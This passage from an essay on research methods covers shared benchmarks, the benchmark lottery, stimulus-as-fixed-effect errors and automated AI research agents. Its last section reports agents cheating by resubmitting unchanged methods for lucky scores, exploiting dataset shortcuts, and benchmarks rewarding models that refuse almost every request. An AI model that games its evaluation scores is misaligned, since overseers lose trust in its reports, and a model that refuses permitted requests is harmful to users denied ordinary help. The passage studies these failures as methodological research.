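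Mistakes are also easier to find when people use the same materials. If two groups get different results from the same data and model, the cause must be their code, their settings or chance. Chandna and colleagues could trace a surprising result to shortened stories because they had the original code.

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes a broader case for sharing. A field progresses fastest, on this account, when researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a defined task with a public score. Each ingredient matters:

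- Without shared code, others cannot build on the winning method. Donoho's example is the Netflix prize of 2009, a million-dollar contest.
- Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders cannot repeat the work.
- Without a defined task, nobody can say whether a later analysis has improved on an earlier one.

With all three, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes, change one part and compare the scores. This attracts more people to the problem and makes their results easier to trust.

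AlpacaFarm supplied all three ingredients (data, code and a score to compete on), while Pythia supplied only the first two. Researchers quickly produced variants of DPO, as Donoho would expect, but many of the reported advantages disappeared when the methods were tuned equally. Donoho accepts that random tweaks can win a close competition, and relies on review by the community to identify the real advances.

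The evidence for this account is mostly historical. Donoho credits these practices, more than deep learning, for the rapid progress in machine learning since about 2012. But he also estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones began to spread, so it is hard to separate the effect of sharing from that of the added computing power.

### The benchmark lottery

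Competing on a shared task works badly if the choice of task decides the winner. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Benchmark Lottery* by recalculating the results of popular benchmarks with different sets of tasks. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Six of about 55 models came first for at least one of those choices. On the Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks reported separately.

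Some of this instability is harmless. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, so small changes could reorder them. Tasks that test different abilities should also sometimes rank models differently. The more serious problem is that a whole field can settle on one set of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with over 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that every one used GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve matching two or more pieces of text. These tasks suit the Transformer, the standard design for language models, because a Transformer can directly relate the words in one text to those in another. A different and equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged work on other designs.

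Dehghani and colleagues place much of the responsibility on reviewers, who often ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when those benchmarks don't suit the method. Newer methods are also at a disadvantage because they compete with methods that researchers have spent years tuning to the benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues still credit shared benchmarks with "incredible progress" and do not reject them.

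Reusing a test set could, in theory, make its scores misleading, because researchers who know how thousands of earlier models scored could raise a new model's score without improving the model. Studies that collected fresh test data for popular image datasets found less of this than the theory allows, and a study of Kaggle competitions found no significant effect. The evidence against relying on one narrow set of tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence against reusing a test. These studies do not cover contamination like Qwen2.5's.

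### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago. Suppose an experimenter shows three nouns and three verbs to many people and measures a difference in their responses. With enough participants, the experimenter can be nearly certain of the difference between those six words, but usually wants to conclude something about nouns and verbs in general. Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A fixed effect is one whose tested values are the only ones of interest, and the fallacy is to treat a sample of words as a fixed effect. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, common tests produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

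The effect can be large in real data. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed brain scans from the public Human Connectome Project dataset. In one task, 111 people had looked at 20 faces and three simple shapes. The standard analysis treats the people as a sample but the pictures as fixed. For the difference between faces and shapes in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, it gave a z-score (the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty) of 26. When the researchers also treated the pictures as a sample, the z-score fell to 2.8. For the difference between angry and fearful faces, it fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is too small to count as evidence of a difference.

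The new analysis lowered z-scores more when a task used fewer stimuli. In another task from the same project, nearly everyone heard the same six language stimuli, and the average z-score fell by 45%. For arithmetic problems drawn from a pool of over 7,000, it fell by only 4%.

Participants in these experiments correspond to studies in the variance formula, and stimuli correspond to artifacts. Westfall and colleagues note that with very few stimuli, even thousands of participants may not be enough to establish an effect. The same limit applies to thousands of training runs on one dataset.

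Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument from stimuli to tasks and research sites. *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited*, a blog post, describes one of his examples. Researchers repeated an experiment in which describing a criminal's appearance made people worse at recognizing the criminal later. They again found a significant effect, but Yarkoni argued that this did not show the effect was general, because the analysis did not treat the materials and locations as samples.

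Yarkoni warns that repeating influential studies can mislead researchers, because a successful repetition appears to confirm a general claim that the original study never supported. Repeating the random-reward experiment only with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 would have carried the same risk.

The statistician Andrew Gelman largely agrees with Yarkoni that results may not generalize to other settings, but argues in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* that a result may not hold even in the setting that produced it. For example, rolling three sixes in ten throws tells us almost nothing about whether a die is loaded. Since many alignment results come from single runs, repeating them on the same artifact is still worthwhile.

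Some claims need only one artifact. For example, a single model can show that a failure is possible, but not that one training method is generally better than another.

### What each safeguard catches

Researchers have several ways to guard against these errors, and each leaves some of them undetected.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | More training runs | Lucky and unlucky runs | Errors common to every run |
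| Several model families | Repeating the training and tuning | Results peculiar to one family | Flaws in a shared dataset or test |
| Evaluators from unrelated families | Scoring saved answers again | One evaluator's quirks | Mistakes common to many models |
| Periodic human labels | Paying raters each time | Gaps between model and human judgments | Mistakes that people also make |
| Pinned versions | Some record-keeping | Unannounced changes to an artifact | Flaws in the pinned version |
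| Retiring an artifact | Rerunning older methods on a new one | Contamination and scores near the maximum | Flaws that the replacement inherits |

Extra seeds reduce only the noise term, s²/N. They are often the easiest safeguard to add, especially when someone has already released the runs, as with *PolyPythias*. But a researcher who has the compute for 20 more training runs should not necessarily use them all on seeds.

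A standard formula from survey sampling helps with this choice. If setting up another artifact costs F and each run costs c, the most efficient number of runs per artifact is:

m = √(F s² / (c t²))

Suppose t and s are equal and a new artifact costs as much as nine runs. The formula gives three runs per artifact. A budget worth 60 runs would cover five artifacts with three runs each, for a standard deviation of 0.52. Spending the whole budget on one artifact would allow 51 runs and give a standard deviation of 1.01. Using several artifacts is better here even though it leaves less than a third as many runs.

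Testing on a second model family takes a lot of work because the researcher has to tune each method again. Without that tuning, a method may appear to fail on the new family only because its settings were wrong. Adding a second evaluator takes much less work, since it can score answers the researcher has already saved. But it has to be unrelated to the first, and two gold reward models can come from the same series even if they are built on different base models.

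Only human labels can reveal a mistake that every available model makes. At the $242 per model that Dubois and colleagues paid, checking 50 variants would cost about $12,000. Checking a few variants from each stage of a project costs less. One check at the start is not enough, because optimization changes the models' answers.

To pin a version, researchers record exactly which file they used, not just its name. This would protect a study from a change like the one reported for Pythia's 14M model. Pinning also preserves known errors, so a developer who corrects a dataset should release the correction under a new label and keep the old version available. Later groups can then reproduce the original result and check whether it holds on the corrected data.

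Retiring a benchmark is the hardest safeguard to time. Dehghani and colleagues describe a benchmark as mature once researchers consider its task solved or can no longer make meaningful progress on it. Someone often then releases a harder version, as happened with SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Scores on the old version aren't comparable with scores on the new one, but researchers can limit this loss by running a few methods on both versions for a while.

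### When AI agents run the experiments

With AI agents, researchers can now run far more studies on the same artifacts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw how the model scored and tried again. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the project paid human researchers $150 an hour.

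The agents normally had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on each of two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

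The results were very different when the agents had only one benchmark. In a test on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the agents' benchmark. On two others it achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave much the same result. Three teams of eight agents, each using a different benchmark, proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method changed the score on benchmarks it had not used by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

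The jailbreak experiment also shows how one artifact can favour a particular kind of method. Two of the three benchmarks gave high scores to models that refused too many requests. On HarmBench, for example, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, while those that passed achieved 28.6%. Without that check, more experiments would have helped the agents find models that refused almost every request.

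*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, suggests the same. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant doing as well as with correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97 for about $18,000, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The researchers then tried two methods on mathematics and code datasets. One worked on both, and the other failed on code. Another attempt, with a production model, raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

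Testing on held-back data from the same dataset did not always reveal such problems. On the mathematics and coding data, the agents found shortcuts, such as choosing the most common answer to a problem, that also worked on harder test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several datasets and testing them on new ones.

Cheap agents will probably increase the number of alignment studies much faster than the number of independent artifacts. This is only an inference from the low cost of the agents' experiments, because neither project measured the effect on the field. If it is right, s²/N will shrink towards zero while t²/k stays nearly the same, so published results will look more certain without becoming much more reliable.

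Picking the best of many attempts adds another error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best score on each problem is the highest of roughly 150, so it is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be expected to exceed their true level by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which was involved in 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged for cheating.

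More searching may also stop helping well before the benchmark scores level off. Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places in the ranking for deception and tested them in simulated conversations, where lower scores were better. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the top-ranked one 5.7. They caution that four methods are too few to show that the benefit had stopped.

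Agents can also converge on the same ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Giving five agents different human ideas made their early jailbreak proposals more varied, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods and did not improve the results. Wen and colleagues, however, found that giving agents different starting directions preserved variety and led to better scores. The two projects used different tasks and gave different kinds of direction, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

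Low costs could also help with the problem, because agents can test each method on several models and datasets as easily as on one. But new human preference data would still be expensive, and artifacts made by the agents might not be independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. They give the example of ten papers that all seem to show a model is safe but depend on one unproven assumption. If a single model designs the experiments, builds the datasets and judges the results, its errors can affect all ten papers even when each uses a different artifact.
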